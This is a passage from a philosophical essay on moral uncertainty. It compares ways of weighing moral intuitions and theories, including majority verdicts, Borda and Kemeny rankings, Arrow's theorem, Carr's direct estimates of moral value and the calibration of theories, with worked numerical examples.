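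Powers would favour a simpler model only when it fits as well as its rival, since a more complex model may explain more. That seems too cautious if moral intuitions are as unreliable as Hanson and Beckstead think. In the promise example, the cubic fitted better, but with errors of typical size 1 the line was still the better bet. Scientists can check such a bet by holding back some of their data and testing the model on it afterwards, but Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to spare, or any clear way of deciding which to hold back.

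### Two rules that agree until the numbers are large

Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, illustrates how a rule can give implausible results outside the cases that made it attractive. Beckstead suggests that people may like it because they feel that quality matters more than quantity, an idea they mostly consider when thinking about people who are well off. Derek Parfit compared two hells. The second contains everyone in the first, suffering just as badly, plus many more people who suffer slightly less. Average well-being is higher in the second hell, so average utilitarianism implies that it is better. Beckstead thinks a counterexample like this can be enough on its own to reject a theory, because it reveals something the theory's supporters hadn't considered and almost everyone is confident that adding miserable lives is bad.

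Often nobody is so confident about the extreme case. Beckstead asks how good it would be for humanity to flourish for another thousand years, and then another thousand after that. Each period might add the same value as the last, or later ones might add less and less. In the second case there might also be a limit that the total could never pass. The same options arise for the size of a population. Here are two invented rules for the value of n equally good lives:

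additive rule: value = n

capped rule: value = n ÷ (1 + n ÷ 1 trillion)

| Population | Additive rule | Capped rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 999,999 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 7.94 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 1 quadrillion | 1 quadrillion | just under 1 trillion |

For any population up to roughly that of today's world, the rules differ by less than 1%, and nobody's intuitions are that precise. At a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) people, they differ by a factor of about a thousand. Suppose we must choose between a certain future with a trillion people and a gamble with a 1% chance of a quadrillion people and a 99% chance of none. Under the additive rule, the gamble is worth 10 trillion and the certain future 1 trillion, so the gamble is worth ten times as much. Under the capped rule, the gamble is worth about 10 billion and the certain future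 500 billion, so the certain future is worth about fifty times as much.

A theory's success with familiar cases is therefore little evidence of its accuracy in very different ones. This is a serious problem for estimating a theory's reliability by testing it on cases where we are already confident, because both rules would pass every such test. The tests rule out theories that fail them, but they can't distinguish between theories that differ only in cases nobody has examined.

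The remaining choice between the two rules depends mostly on priors. The additive rule is simpler because it has no cap to set, but that seems a weak reason for staking a trillion lives on a 1% chance. Beckstead favours adding up the value of periods of history, partly because it seems we can say how good another flourishing period would be without knowing how long humanity has already flourished. This is also an intuition, but about a general claim.

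Consulting intuitions about the huge population directly might not help. Beckstead reports that people would pay about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000 if they considered only one of the two options. A rule fitted to answers like these would soon give extra people almost no weight. The appeal of a cap may come partly from this insensitivity to large numbers. If so, that appeal is evidence about human psychology and not about the value of lives.

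### Errors that people share

Even in the ordinary range, more data reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Averaging 100 independent judgements reduces the typical error to a tenth. But if everyone judged broken promises 3 points too harshly, a line fitted to a million judgements would be 3 points too high throughout, and it would still fit them closely.

Beckstead compares two compasses. The first swings up to 90 degrees either side of north, equally often each way, so anyone who watches it for long enough can work out where north is. Someone takes a single reading from the first compass and sets the second to swing around that direction. The second is better than nothing, but watching it for longer only reveals the direction it was set to, which may not be north.

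Evolution and culture could both have set people's moral intuitions in this way. Beckstead cites the long history of confident and widespread mistakes about slaves, women and religious minorities, which even the best philosophers made. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. Greene (2017) compares acquiring intuitions to a learning process, which needs representative data and good training. A culture's training may simply reinforce its differences from other cultures, so Greene trusts intuitions more about everyday dealings within a group than about disputes between groups. Shared bias also makes agreement among theories weaker evidence that they are right, since several theories may have been fitted to the same mistakes.

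The natural reply is to find the intuitions most likely to be biased and give them less weight. Hanson takes two warning signs from other philosophers. One is an origin that depended heavily on chance. Most intelligent social species might come to feel that promises should be kept, so that intuition looks safer than one that arose from an accident of history. The other is a hidden bias towards oneself or one's group, as with slaveholders who sincerely felt that they were protecting slaves from a freedom the slaves couldn't manage.

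Hanson thinks intuitions about health care show both signs. On his account, our ancestors looked after sick allies largely to show loyalty, and people today are mostly unaware of this motive. He recommends finding principles that fit our intuitions about other subjects and applying them to health care, like drawing a curve across a gap in the data. A wider gap tends to call for a simpler curve. This "might, but need not" lead someone to a theory as simple as utilitarianism. The argument about health care depends on a particular evolutionary story, and Hanson acknowledges that no such story is widely accepted.

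Hanson's remedy works best where there are trustworthy intuitions on both sides of the gap. Health policy is surrounded by other kinds of policy, but there are no familiar cases beyond a population of a quadrillion to constrain the curve. The remedy also deals only with biases that someone has noticed. Beckstead imagines a child dropping large and small pellets on a carpet. If we have found mostly large ones, we should expect that many small ones remain, because they are harder to see. Moral biases are harder to detect than errors of arithmetic or memory, so we have probably found a smaller share of them.

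### Calling an intuition an error

A forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky. Powers concedes that ethicists have nothing similar to look at when a model tells them to divert a trolley. A critic could then ask what entitles anyone to call an intuition mistaken. If intuitions are the only access people have to moral truth, there seems to be nothing to check them against. (Whether there is a single truth for them to miss is a further question.)

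But people can know that a set of judgements contains an error without knowing the truth. Beckstead illustrates this with Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which compares three populations. In A, ten billion people have very good lives. A+ adds ten billion others whose lives are less good but still well worth living. In B, the same twenty billion people are all equally well off, much better off than the second group in A+ but much worse off than the first. Many people judge that A+ is no worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. But if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A should be better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement. So at least one of the three judgements is false, unless "better than" is not transitive, which is also hard to believe.

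Experiments provide similar evidence. Beckstead cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which philosophers' verdicts on standard moral cases depended on the order in which they read the cases. The order does not affect whether an act is wrong, so if an act seems wrong in one order and permissible in another, one of those verdicts is mistaken.

Neither kind of evidence shows which judgement to give up, so people have to rely on other moral judgements to decide. In another experiment that Beckstead describes, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. He calls this an error because the number of people saved is the same. Someone who thought proportions mattered could disagree, but Beckstead answers that if they did matter, an aid agency could strengthen everyone's obligations by dividing a large camp into smaller ones.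 Most people will find that absurd, but this reaction is another intuition. The critic is therefore right that nobody can check moral intuitions without relying on others. People can still use some intuitions to correct others, provided that most of them don't share the same mistake.

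## Combining verdicts and rankings, which needs no common unit

Theories can correct one another much as intuitions can. The simplest method is to compare their verdicts on whether an act is wrong. This needs no common unit, because these verdicts have no magnitude, and each theory only has to classify acts as wrong or not. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, describes how varied theories could otherwise be. One might recognise infinite values, another might rank options without measuring the differences, and an extreme libertarian view might consist only of prohibitions, without ranking the acts it allows. Tarsney finds it plausible that all theories nonetheless sort the options in any situation into permissible and impermissible ones.

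### Agreement about famine relief

In *How to Know What Should Be So*, Zarri asks whether moral theories can guide someone who doesn't know which of them is true. The question comes from the philosopher Mylan Engel's example of a man who won't give to famine relief because every argument for giving depends on a theory with serious flaws. Engel replies that every theory has flaws, so the same reasoning would also excuse rape.

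Zarri proposes listing the viable theories and checking whether all or most of them agree about an act. If all or most condemn it, the act is permissible only if every theory that condemns it is false. Zarri thinks this becomes less likely as the majority grows. The argument assumes that some moral theory is true.

To be viable, a theory must be coherent, cover many kinds of case, give fairly specific guidance that experts can agree on, and contain nothing that science has shown to be false. It also must not demand what is psychologically impossible. Zarri drops the form of utilitarianism that counts only pleasant feelings, because research suggests that people soon return to their usual level of happiness whatever happens to them. Zarri also drops virtue ethics, because experiments suggest that people lack stable character traits. In one experiment, shoppers were far more likely to help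 a stranger if they had just found a dime in a phone booth.

The remaining theories all support giving to famine relief, but for different reasons. Utilitarians must give because they can prevent suffering without sacrificing anything nearly as important. Kantians must give because hunger destroys people's ability to act autonomously. Ross's list of duties includes one to help others. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Zarri adds that they shouldn't know which society they belong to either, and would then want rich societies to help poor ones. Strict libertarians recognise no duty to help anyone, but they think people must compensate those they harm, and rich countries have harmed poor ones through overfishing and global warming. Zarri has doubts about Ross's theory, so checks that the verdict is the same without it.

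This agreement is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how Zarri interprets the theories. A libertarian could deny that people owe compensation for harm they merely benefited from. The theories also agree only on whether to give, not on how much. Under the utilitarian argument, a person must keep giving until she would have to sacrifice something nearly as important as the harm her giving prevents. Onora O'Neill's Kantian argument is much vaguer about the amount. On her view, everyone must do something about hunger, though nobody can do everything.

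Zarri doesn't claim that these shared verdicts form a composite theory. The theories agree on what to do in a particular situation but not on why, so their shared verdicts about many situations would probably not fit together well enough to form one. Where the theories disagree too much, the method gives no guidance.

### When the number of theories counts

If theories exclude one another, the number that agree is irrelevant. At most one of them is true, so the probability that an act is wrong is the sum of a person's credences in the theories that condemn it. Suppose nine theories condemn an act and a tenth permits it, and she has a credence of 0.02 in each of the nine and 0.82 in the tenth. The probability that the act is wrong is then 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. Splitting one of the nine into two versions would enlarge the majority but leave this probability unchanged, because she would have to divide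 her credence in that theory between the two versions.

Zarri also argues that considering more theories gives a more representative sample of all the viable ones, including those nobody has thought of yet. That would be a good reason to care about the number of theories if philosophers picked them at random, but they usually develop new theories by modifying old ones, so a long list may still cover only a small part of the range of viable theories.

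On the approximation view, the number of theories can matter, because several theories can be reliable at once even if all are false. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out the basic result for juries. If jurors make errors independently and each has the same probability of being right, above 50%, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

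Suppose five theories are each right about 70% of acts, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So the majority is right 84% of the time. With eleven such theories, this rises to 92%. But the theorem also implies that if each theory is right less than half the time, following the majority is worse than following any one theory. If each of five theories were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 32% of the time.

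### Shared mistakes

Real theories don't err independently, since philosophers have fitted many of them to the same intuitions. Suppose that in half of all cases, all five theories repeat one shared intuition, which is right 70% of the time, and that in the other half their errors are independent. The majority is then right 0.5 × 0.837 + 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 77% of the time. Each theory is still right 70% of the time, but consulting five instead of one adds only about 7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with the 14 it would add if all their errors were independent.

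The effect on unanimous verdicts is much larger. The following table shows how likely a verdict is to be right, given how the five theories split. It assumes that the person initially thought the act equally likely to be wrong or permissible, and that the theories are equally reliable about both kinds of act.

| Split among the five theories | All errors independent | Shared intuition in half of all cases |
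|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 74% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 70% |

If the theories sometimes repeat a shared intuition, a verdict reached by four of the five is more trustworthy than a unanimous one. The dissenting theory shows that they aren't all repeating the intuition, so the four that agree provide four separate pieces of evidence. When all five agree, they are usually repeating it, and the person has little more evidence than one theory would give her. This is a problem for Zarri, who treats unanimity as the best possible evidence.

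How often theories agree is evidence about whether they are independent. Five theories that were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would be unanimous in only 17% of cases. With the shared intuition, they would be unanimous in 59%. The major moral theories agree about most everyday acts, which suggests that they are far from independent. However, part of the explanation may be that everyday cases are easy and all the theories get them right. Their agreement that torturing someone for fun is wrong, for example, need not come from a shared intuition.

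A better test is whether the theories reach the verdict from different premises. The arguments for famine relief meet this test fairly well, because a claim about preventing suffering and a claim about compensating victims could easily have led to different conclusions. They would meet it better if nobody had set out to find an argument from each theory for the same conclusion.

### Rankings as estimates of a true ranking

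Yes-or-no verdicts are of little use to someone choosing between several permissible options. Many theories also rank options, and voting theory offers several ways to combine rankings. Condorcet saw an election as a way of finding the truth when voters sometimes make mistakes, whereas voting theorists usually see it as a way of settling a conflict between people who want different things. Young (2013), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, first printed in 1988, follows Condorcet in treating voting rules as methods of estimating which ranking, or which option, is really best. Condorcet's reading suits the approximation view well, since the ideal morality would supply the true ranking.

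Suppose a person wants to give to one of three charities, A, B and C. Three of the theories she consults rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. She could combine these rankings in at least two ways.

Borda's rule gives an option one point for each option below it in each ranking. A gets two points from each of three theories, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the other two, for a total of 7. C gets 2, so B comes first.

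Kemeny's rule compares the options in pairs and selects the ranking that agrees with the most of the theories' judgements about those pairs. Three of the five theories rank A above B, three rank A above C, and all five rank B above C. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 of the 15 judgements, more than any other ranking, so A comes first.

To see which rule gives the better estimate, suppose that each theory is right about any given pair with probability p, that all errors are independent, and that the six possible rankings were equally likely to begin with. If the true ranking agrees with n of the 15 judgements, the theories made n correct judgements and 15 − n mistakes. The probability of this is proportional to pⁿ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ⁿ, and therefore to (p ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ. The ratio p ÷ (1 − p) is 1.2 if p is 6/11 and 2 if p is 2/3.

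| Possible true ranking | Judgements it agrees with | Weight if p = 6/11 (1.2ⁿ) | Weight if p = 2/3 (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11 | 7.43 | 2048 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2.99 | 64 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 6.19 | 1024 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 5.16 | 512 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 2.49 | 32 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 2.07 | 16 |

An option's chance of being the best is the total weight of the two rankings that put it first, divided by the weight of all six. If p is 6/11, A's two rankings have a weight of 7.43 + 2.99 = 10.42 out of 26.33, or 40%, and B's have 6.19 + 5.16 = 11.35, or 43%, so B is more likely to be the best charity. If p is 2/3, A's have 2112 out of 3696, or 57%, and B's have 1536, or 42%, so A is more likely to be the best. The two are equally likely to be the best when p is about 0.59.

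A, B, C is the most likely ranking in both cases, because Kemeny's rule always picks the ranking with the highest weight. But the option at the top of that ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. When the theories are only slightly better than chance, no ranking is much more likely than the others, and B has a good chance of being best because two fairly likely rankings put it first. Young concludes that Condorcet found the correct rule for estimating the whole ranking, but that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option.

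When p is close to 50%, Borda's rule picks the option most likely to be best, because the weights are close to 1 and rise almost linearly with n. We can therefore add up the numbers of agreements instead of the weights. The two rankings with A first agree with 11 + 6 = 17 judgements, the two with B first with 10 + 9 = 19, and the two with C first with 5 + 4 = 9. Each total is twice the option's Borda score plus 5.

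Theories can also differ in reliability. A theory that is right about 90% of pairs is nine times as likely to be right about a given pair as wrong. Three independent theories that are each right about two-thirds of pairs are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely to all be right as to all be wrong. So if the 90% theory ranks A above B and the other three rank B above A, a person who trusts these figures should think that A is probably better. In practice, she would have only rough estimates of the reliabilities, so she would do well to check whether the answer changes across the plausible range.

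### Borda's rule as a compromise

MacAskill and colleagues also recommend Borda's rule for a person whose theories only rank options, but they use it to find a fair compromise between theories that might each be true. They treat each theory as a voter, with votes in proportion to the person's credence in it.

They illustrate the idea with Julia, a judge who is confident that a man accused of murder is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she convicts him, the crowd will go home. She could also call for a retrial, which would probably prevent the riot and lead to an acquittal later.

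| Theory | Credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| A theory based on duties | 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

If Julia followed the theory she finds most likely, or chose the option most likely to be best, she would convict an innocent man. Yet she is almost as confident that a retrial is best, and certain that it's at least second best. Borda's rule takes this into account. If we weight the points by her credences, the retrial gets 0.35 + 2 × 0.34 + 0.31 = 1.34, acquittal gets 0.34 + 2 × 0.31 = 0.96, and conviction gets 2 × 0.35 = 0.70.

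Kemeny's rule would also recommend a retrial here, because the retrial beats each of the other options head-to-head. Rules that always choose such an option when there is one are called Condorcet methods, and voting theorists generally regard them as the best available. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods for violating what they call Updating Consistency, the condition that if a person becomes more confident in a theory, the recommendation shouldn't get worse according to that theory. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method violates the corresponding condition for elections.

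Their example is a commander who has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C), or go in heavily armed and kill all the enemy soldiers (D). Her credences in five moral views are as follows:

| Ranking | Credence at first | Credence after new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
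| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

One simple Condorcet method chooses the option whose largest head-to-head defeat is the smallest. At first it recommends D. The commander then hears new arguments for the view in the last row, which ranks D above B, and the method switches from D to B. Borda's rule gives more sensible results, since it switches from A to D, which the last view ranks higher.

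This is a strong objection to Condorcet methods as compromises, but not as estimates. Suppose the commander consults 16 theories in the proportions of the middle column, and each ranks two-thirds of pairs correctly, with independent errors. The calculation used for the charities gives D a 46% chance of being the best option and B a 4% chance. She then finds four more theories, which all rank the options C, D, B, A. D's chance falls to 13% and B's rises to 38%, although all four new theories rank D above B. They also rank C above D, which makes D much less likely to be the best, and most of the 20 theories rank B above C. This change follows from the evidence, so a person who wants an estimate has no reason to insist on Updating Consistency.

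MacAskill and colleagues need one more condition, Cancellation, to single out Borda's rule. Under Cancellation, if a person thinks that in every pair of options each is equally likely to be better than the other, then all the options are equally good choices. Suppose she has 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A. Some people would choose B because it can't be the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues answer that choosing B for this reason is a form of risk aversion, and that someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness wherever she can should be risk-neutral here too. On the estimation model, two equally reliable theories with these opposite rankings also leave A, B and C equally likely to be the best.

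The two justifications also weight theories differently, with a compromise using the person's credence in each theory and an estimate using each theory's reliability.

### Arrow's theorem and irrelevant options

In the charity example, B wins under Borda's rule only because C is available. If C closes, A wins by 3 points to 2, because three theories rank A above B and two rank B above A. This happens even though nobody was going to choose C, which all five theories rank below B.

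The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of theories, and we want a rule that turns any set of rankings into one overall ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

- If every theory ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
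- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the theories rank those two.
- No single theory always determines the overall ranking.

Most voting rules, including Borda's and Kemeny's, violate the middle condition. A hiring example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how Kemeny's rule does so. A manager must choose one of three candidates: a single mother with no other prospect of work (A), a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background (B), and a young black man from a poor background who has other options (C). He has 30% credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. In head-to-head comparisons, A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats A by 70% to 30%. The majorities form a cycle, although each view is consistent.

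Both Borda's rule and Kemeny's put C first. If the single mother withdraws, both put B first, although nothing about B or C has changed. Someone who followed the majority on each pair separately would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This circle also supports Zarri's doubt that shared verdicts could form a theory.

Arrow's middle condition is too strict for estimates. In the charity example, C helps us compare A and B. All five theories rank B above C, but only three rank A above C, which is indirect evidence that B is better than A. A tennis fan reasons similarly when she compares two players by their results against a third.

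But sometimes an additional option provides no evidence. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, criticises Borda's rule as highly sensitive to inferior options and to "clones", minor variants of an option already on the list. In an example MacAskill and colleagues discuss, Sophie sees a runaway train and can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts it towards one person, or push a large man in front of it.

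| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.4 | Switch, push, nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 0.3 | Nothing, then switch and push tied |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 0.3 | Nothing, switch, push |

To allow for the tie, each option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Flicking the switch then scores 0.5 overall, doing nothing 0.4 and pushing −0.9, so Sophie should flick the switch. If she then notices that she can flick it left or right, with the same result, each way of flicking it still scores 0.5. But doing nothing rises to 0.6, because the two Kantian theories now rank three options below it instead of two. By this method she should now let five people die because the switch moves in two directions, which is absurd.

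On the estimation model, the mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Once a theory ranks doing nothing above flicking the switch left, its ranking of doing nothing above flicking it right adds no new evidence. MacAskill and colleagues solve the problem by giving each option a size. If the three original options each have a size of 1/3, the two ways of flicking the switch have 1/6 each. An option's score is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. Flicking the switch then comes first again, however finely we divide it.

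The right choice of sizes isn't always clear. If someone can either keep her money or give it to one of a thousand charities, giving could count as one option or a thousand. Nehring instead proposes varying how much each comparison counts, with weights that depend on the rankings.

A more radical solution would be to score each option against all conceivable options, so that it wouldn't matter which ones were available. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this because nobody could work out the scores. They prefer to use only the options a person has, which means accepting that the recommendation can change when one of them disappears.

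### What rankings leave out

For theories that only rank options, these methods use all the information there is. (Borda's rule arguably uses more, since it treats every step in a ranking as equal.) But if a theory also measures how much better one option is than another, the methods ignore that. Susan's two views about chimpanzees rank her three ways of using the drug in exactly opposite orders, with splitting it in the middle, so Borda's rule treats all three as equally good. She should split the drug because splitting is a close second on both views, but the rankings don't show how close it is.

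Someone who uses rankings to estimate the truth has the same problem. In the charity example, with theories that are right about two-thirds of pairs, A has a 57% chance of being the best charity and a 14% chance of being the worst, while B's chances are 42% and 3%. She should choose A if the worst charity is nearly as good as the others, but B if the worst does serious harm, so she can't decide without some idea of how large the differences are.

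MacAskill and colleagues therefore use Borda's rule only for theories that only rank options, and look for other methods when theories also measure how much better one option is than another. Carr's vegan example has only two options, so Borda's rule and Kemeny's both follow the theory with 99% credence and recommend staying non-vegan. Both rules would recommend this whether the other theory treated eating meat as a minor fault or as the moral equivalent of mass murder.

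## Estimating how much is at stake

To take account of how much is at stake, a person needs a way to judge how large moral differences are, even if her theories share no unit. In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Carr suggests estimating the size of these differences directly, without using the theories.

### One unknown utility function

Carr assumes that some moral theory is correct and that it determines a utility (her word for choiceworthiness) for every option. Nobody knows these utilities, but people can still have beliefs about them, just as someone can have beliefs about the height of the tallest person in a room without knowing who that is. Philosophers call such beliefs *de dicto* because they are about whatever fits a description, in this case "the actual moral utility function".

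The person starts by choosing two outcomes that she is sure differ in value, and gives each a number. This fixes the scale. She then divides her credence among the values that each option might have on that scale, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives a formula for this, which in the notation used earlier is

expected utility of A = C(u(A) = v₁) × v₁ + C(u(A) = v₂) × v₂ + …

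where u is the actual moral utility function and v₁, v₂ and so on are the values that option A might have. Suppose she gives a morally neutral act 0 and breaking a trivial promise −1. If she has 90% credence that eating a steak is neutral and 10% credence that it scores −20, its expected utility is −2. She should treat eating the steak as twice as bad as breaking the promise. No moral theory appears anywhere in the calculation.

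Carr compares wondering how bad it is to eat meat with wondering how much one person likes coffee. Suppose a host knows that her guest prefers tea to water, so she sets water at 0 and tea at 1. She thinks coffee is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5 to him. Its expected value is 1.25, so she makes coffee. She is unsure about one guest's tastes and hasn't compared the tastes of two people, one who prefers coffee and one who prefers tea. On Carr's view, someone who wonders how bad it is to eat meat is likewise unsure about one morality, so she doesn't have to compare two.

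One objection is that the scale is arbitrary. Carr accepts this but thinks it does no harm, since every utility scale is arbitrary in the same way. Another objection is that nothing in the proposal constrains the credences, so the person could just as well have given the steak a 10% chance of scoring −20,000. Carr answers that ordinary decision theory has the same gap, since decision theorists explain how to choose given one's credences and leave it to others to explain which credences are reasonable. This is fair, but the host can at least get evidence by watching what her guest orders, and it is less clear what evidence anyone has about how many broken promises a steak is worth.

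### Aboodi's two fish-eaters

Aboodi agrees that nothing is left to compare once all of a person's hypotheses are on one scale, but asks how she could justifiably put them there. His first example is Extani, who is unsure whether he may eat fish because he is torn between W. D. Ross and Peter Singer, a utilitarian known for defending animals. To remove the theories from the case, Aboodi imagines that Extani finds a blog post by Singer recommending that people maximize the expected value of a function F1, and an old manuscript by Ross recommending the same for a function F2. Extani is now unsure only which function gives the right answer about fish. But he has no reason to think that F1 and F2 use the same unit, so he still needs an exchange rate. Aboodi thinks this is typical when people are uncertain because experts or peers disagree.

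His second example, Inti, is uncertain because of her own intuitions. Animal suffering seems negligible to her compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this is a prejudice against other species. If the intuition is right, eating the fish is better than a neutral act, such as leaning slightly to the left, and avoiding it is worse. She scores eating the fish at 1, the neutral act at 0 and avoiding the fish at −1. She then supposes that the intuition is wrong and scores both options again in the same unit. Her frustration at missing a meal she craves would be just as bad, so avoiding the fish stays at −1, but eating it falls to −6.

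| Option | Animal suffering negligible (credence 0.5) | Animal suffering matters like human suffering (credence 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Avoid the fish | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should therefore avoid the fish. Eating it would be the better choice only if her credence in the second hypothesis fell below 2/7, or about 29%.

Dividing the scores in the second column by 3 would also make eating the better choice, with an expected value of −0.5 against −0.67 for avoiding. Inti has a reason to reject this rescaling, because it would make her frustration count for only a third as much if animal suffering mattered, and she thinks her frustration counts the same whether or not animal suffering matters. Extani has no such reason to rule out any exchange rate between F1 and F2.

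Aboodi points out that Inti's comparison would be just as good if she thought of her two hypotheses as moral theories. The comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses herself, in one unit. Inti's case shows that people can sometimes follow Carr's proposal, but she may be able to do so only because she could have compared the theories anyway. Carr hasn't given a case where her method works but comparing theories would be unjustified.

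Most people who study moral philosophy are in Extani's position at least sometimes, because they learn their theories from other people. They could try to rebuild those theories from their own intuitions, as Inti does. But they would then have to trust their intuitions about how much worse one option is than another, such as Inti's judgement that eating the fish is six times as bad as avoiding it.

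### Calibrating two theories

Someone who holds the approximation view can treat moral theories as instruments that measure the same thing on different scales. She could calibrate a theory by choosing two outcomes as anchor cases and using their difference in value to fix the unit, just as someone can calibrate a thermometer by marking where the liquid stands in melting ice and in boiling water.

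In a hypothetical case, a woman has promised to meet a friend, and on the way she sees a stranger who needs help. The first theory might be a form of utilitarianism, and the second might give more weight to promises.

| Outcome | Score on theory 1 | Score on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x: she does neither | 0 | 100 |
| y: she only keeps the promise | 10 | 102 |
| w: she only helps the stranger | 20 | 101 |
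| z: she does both | 30 | 103 |

Suppose she sets x at 0 and y at 1, so that keeping the promise is worth one unit. On theory 1, z is 30 points above x and y is 10 points above it, which puts z at 3. On theory 2, z is 3 points above x and y is 2 points above it, which puts z at 1.5. She now has two estimates of the true value of doing both.

If she thinks one theory is more accurate, she should give its estimate more weight. Suppose the errors of the two calibrated theories are independent, with no bias, and have standard deviations (roughly, typical sizes) of 1 for theory 1 and 0.5 for theory 2. The standard method is to weight each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the combined estimate is

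(1 × 3 + 4 × 1.5) ÷ (1 + 4) = 1.8

with a typical error of about 0.45, slightly less than that of theory 2 alone. The same method puts w at 0.8. If she can't do both, she should keep her promise.

This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If their correlation were 0.5, the best weighted average would give theory 1 no weight and put z at 1.5. Theory 1's error would then be theory 2's error plus extra noise, so theory 1 would add no useful information.

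Calibrating the theories also makes them commensurable with each other. If 10 points on theory 1 and 2 points on theory 2 both measure the value of keeping the promise, then one point on theory 2 is worth five on theory 1. Anyone who thinks there can be no exchange rate between the two theories must therefore reject at least one of the calibrations. The approximation view still needs a common unit, and it gets one from the anchor cases, where the person has to judge that two theories are measuring the same difference in value.

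She also has to trust each theory's scores for the anchors, since a mistake there affects every other estimate. On theory 2, keeping the promise adds only 2 points. If that figure could be off by 1 in either direction, the estimate for z could be anywhere from 1 to 3. On theory 1 it adds 10 points, so an error of 1 point would move the estimate from 3 to about 2.7 or 3.3. Good anchors are therefore outcomes whose scores differ by much more than the likely error in those scores.

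A theory that only ranks options can't be calibrated, but *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether any credible theory is purely ordinal in this way. Such a theory would rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity first, giving it $4,999 second, and bombing a school third, without implying that the second option is only a little worse than the first and the third is a lot worse. This seems absurd, so even theories that can't assign precise numbers may contain some rough information about how much better one option is than another.

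### What happens with a different anchor

The woman could have used helping the stranger as her unit instead of keeping the promise. With x at 0 and w at 1, z is 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 on theory 1 and 3 ÷ 1 = 3 on theory 2. More is now at stake on theory 2 rather than theory 1, although neither theory has changed. One point on theory 2 is now worth 20 points on theory 1 instead of five.

If she thought the two theories equally reliable, the choice of anchor would decide what she should do. With the promise as the unit, helping the stranger is worth 2 on one theory and 0.5 on the other, which averages 1.25, so she should help the stranger. With helping as the unit, the promise is worth 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so she should keep the promise. In the original example she trusted theory 2 more, which makes the advice less dependent on the anchor. If the errors are still 1 and 0.5 in the new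 unit, the promise is worth 1.7 times as much as helping, so she should keep it with either anchor.

The same reversal occurs in an example from Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*. Two elephants and one human are about to feel pain, and someone can spare either the human or both elephants. He thinks it equally likely that each individual counts the same and that individuals count in proportion to their number of neurons. The example assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. If he takes sparing the human as his unit, sparing the elephants is worth either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so sparing the elephants looks better. If he takes sparing the elephants as his unit, sparing the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so sparing the human looks better.

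The essay then considers a case where this difficulty has a solution. Suppose someone is sure that happiness depends on the firing of neurons in certain parts of the brain. Scientists have measured this firing in humans, and a happy human scores 1. They know less about elephants, so two happy elephants might score either 2 or 0.5. Creating the elephants instead of the human would gain 1 or lose 0.5, which is a good bet. She can't reverse the argument to favor the human, because the human scores 1 whatever scientists discover about elephants. But if she is unsure which of two moral views is right, she can rescale one of them, as in Carr's vegan example. If she multiplies the scores by 1,000 on the view that neurons matter, the human's expected score is 500.5 and the elephants' is only 251.

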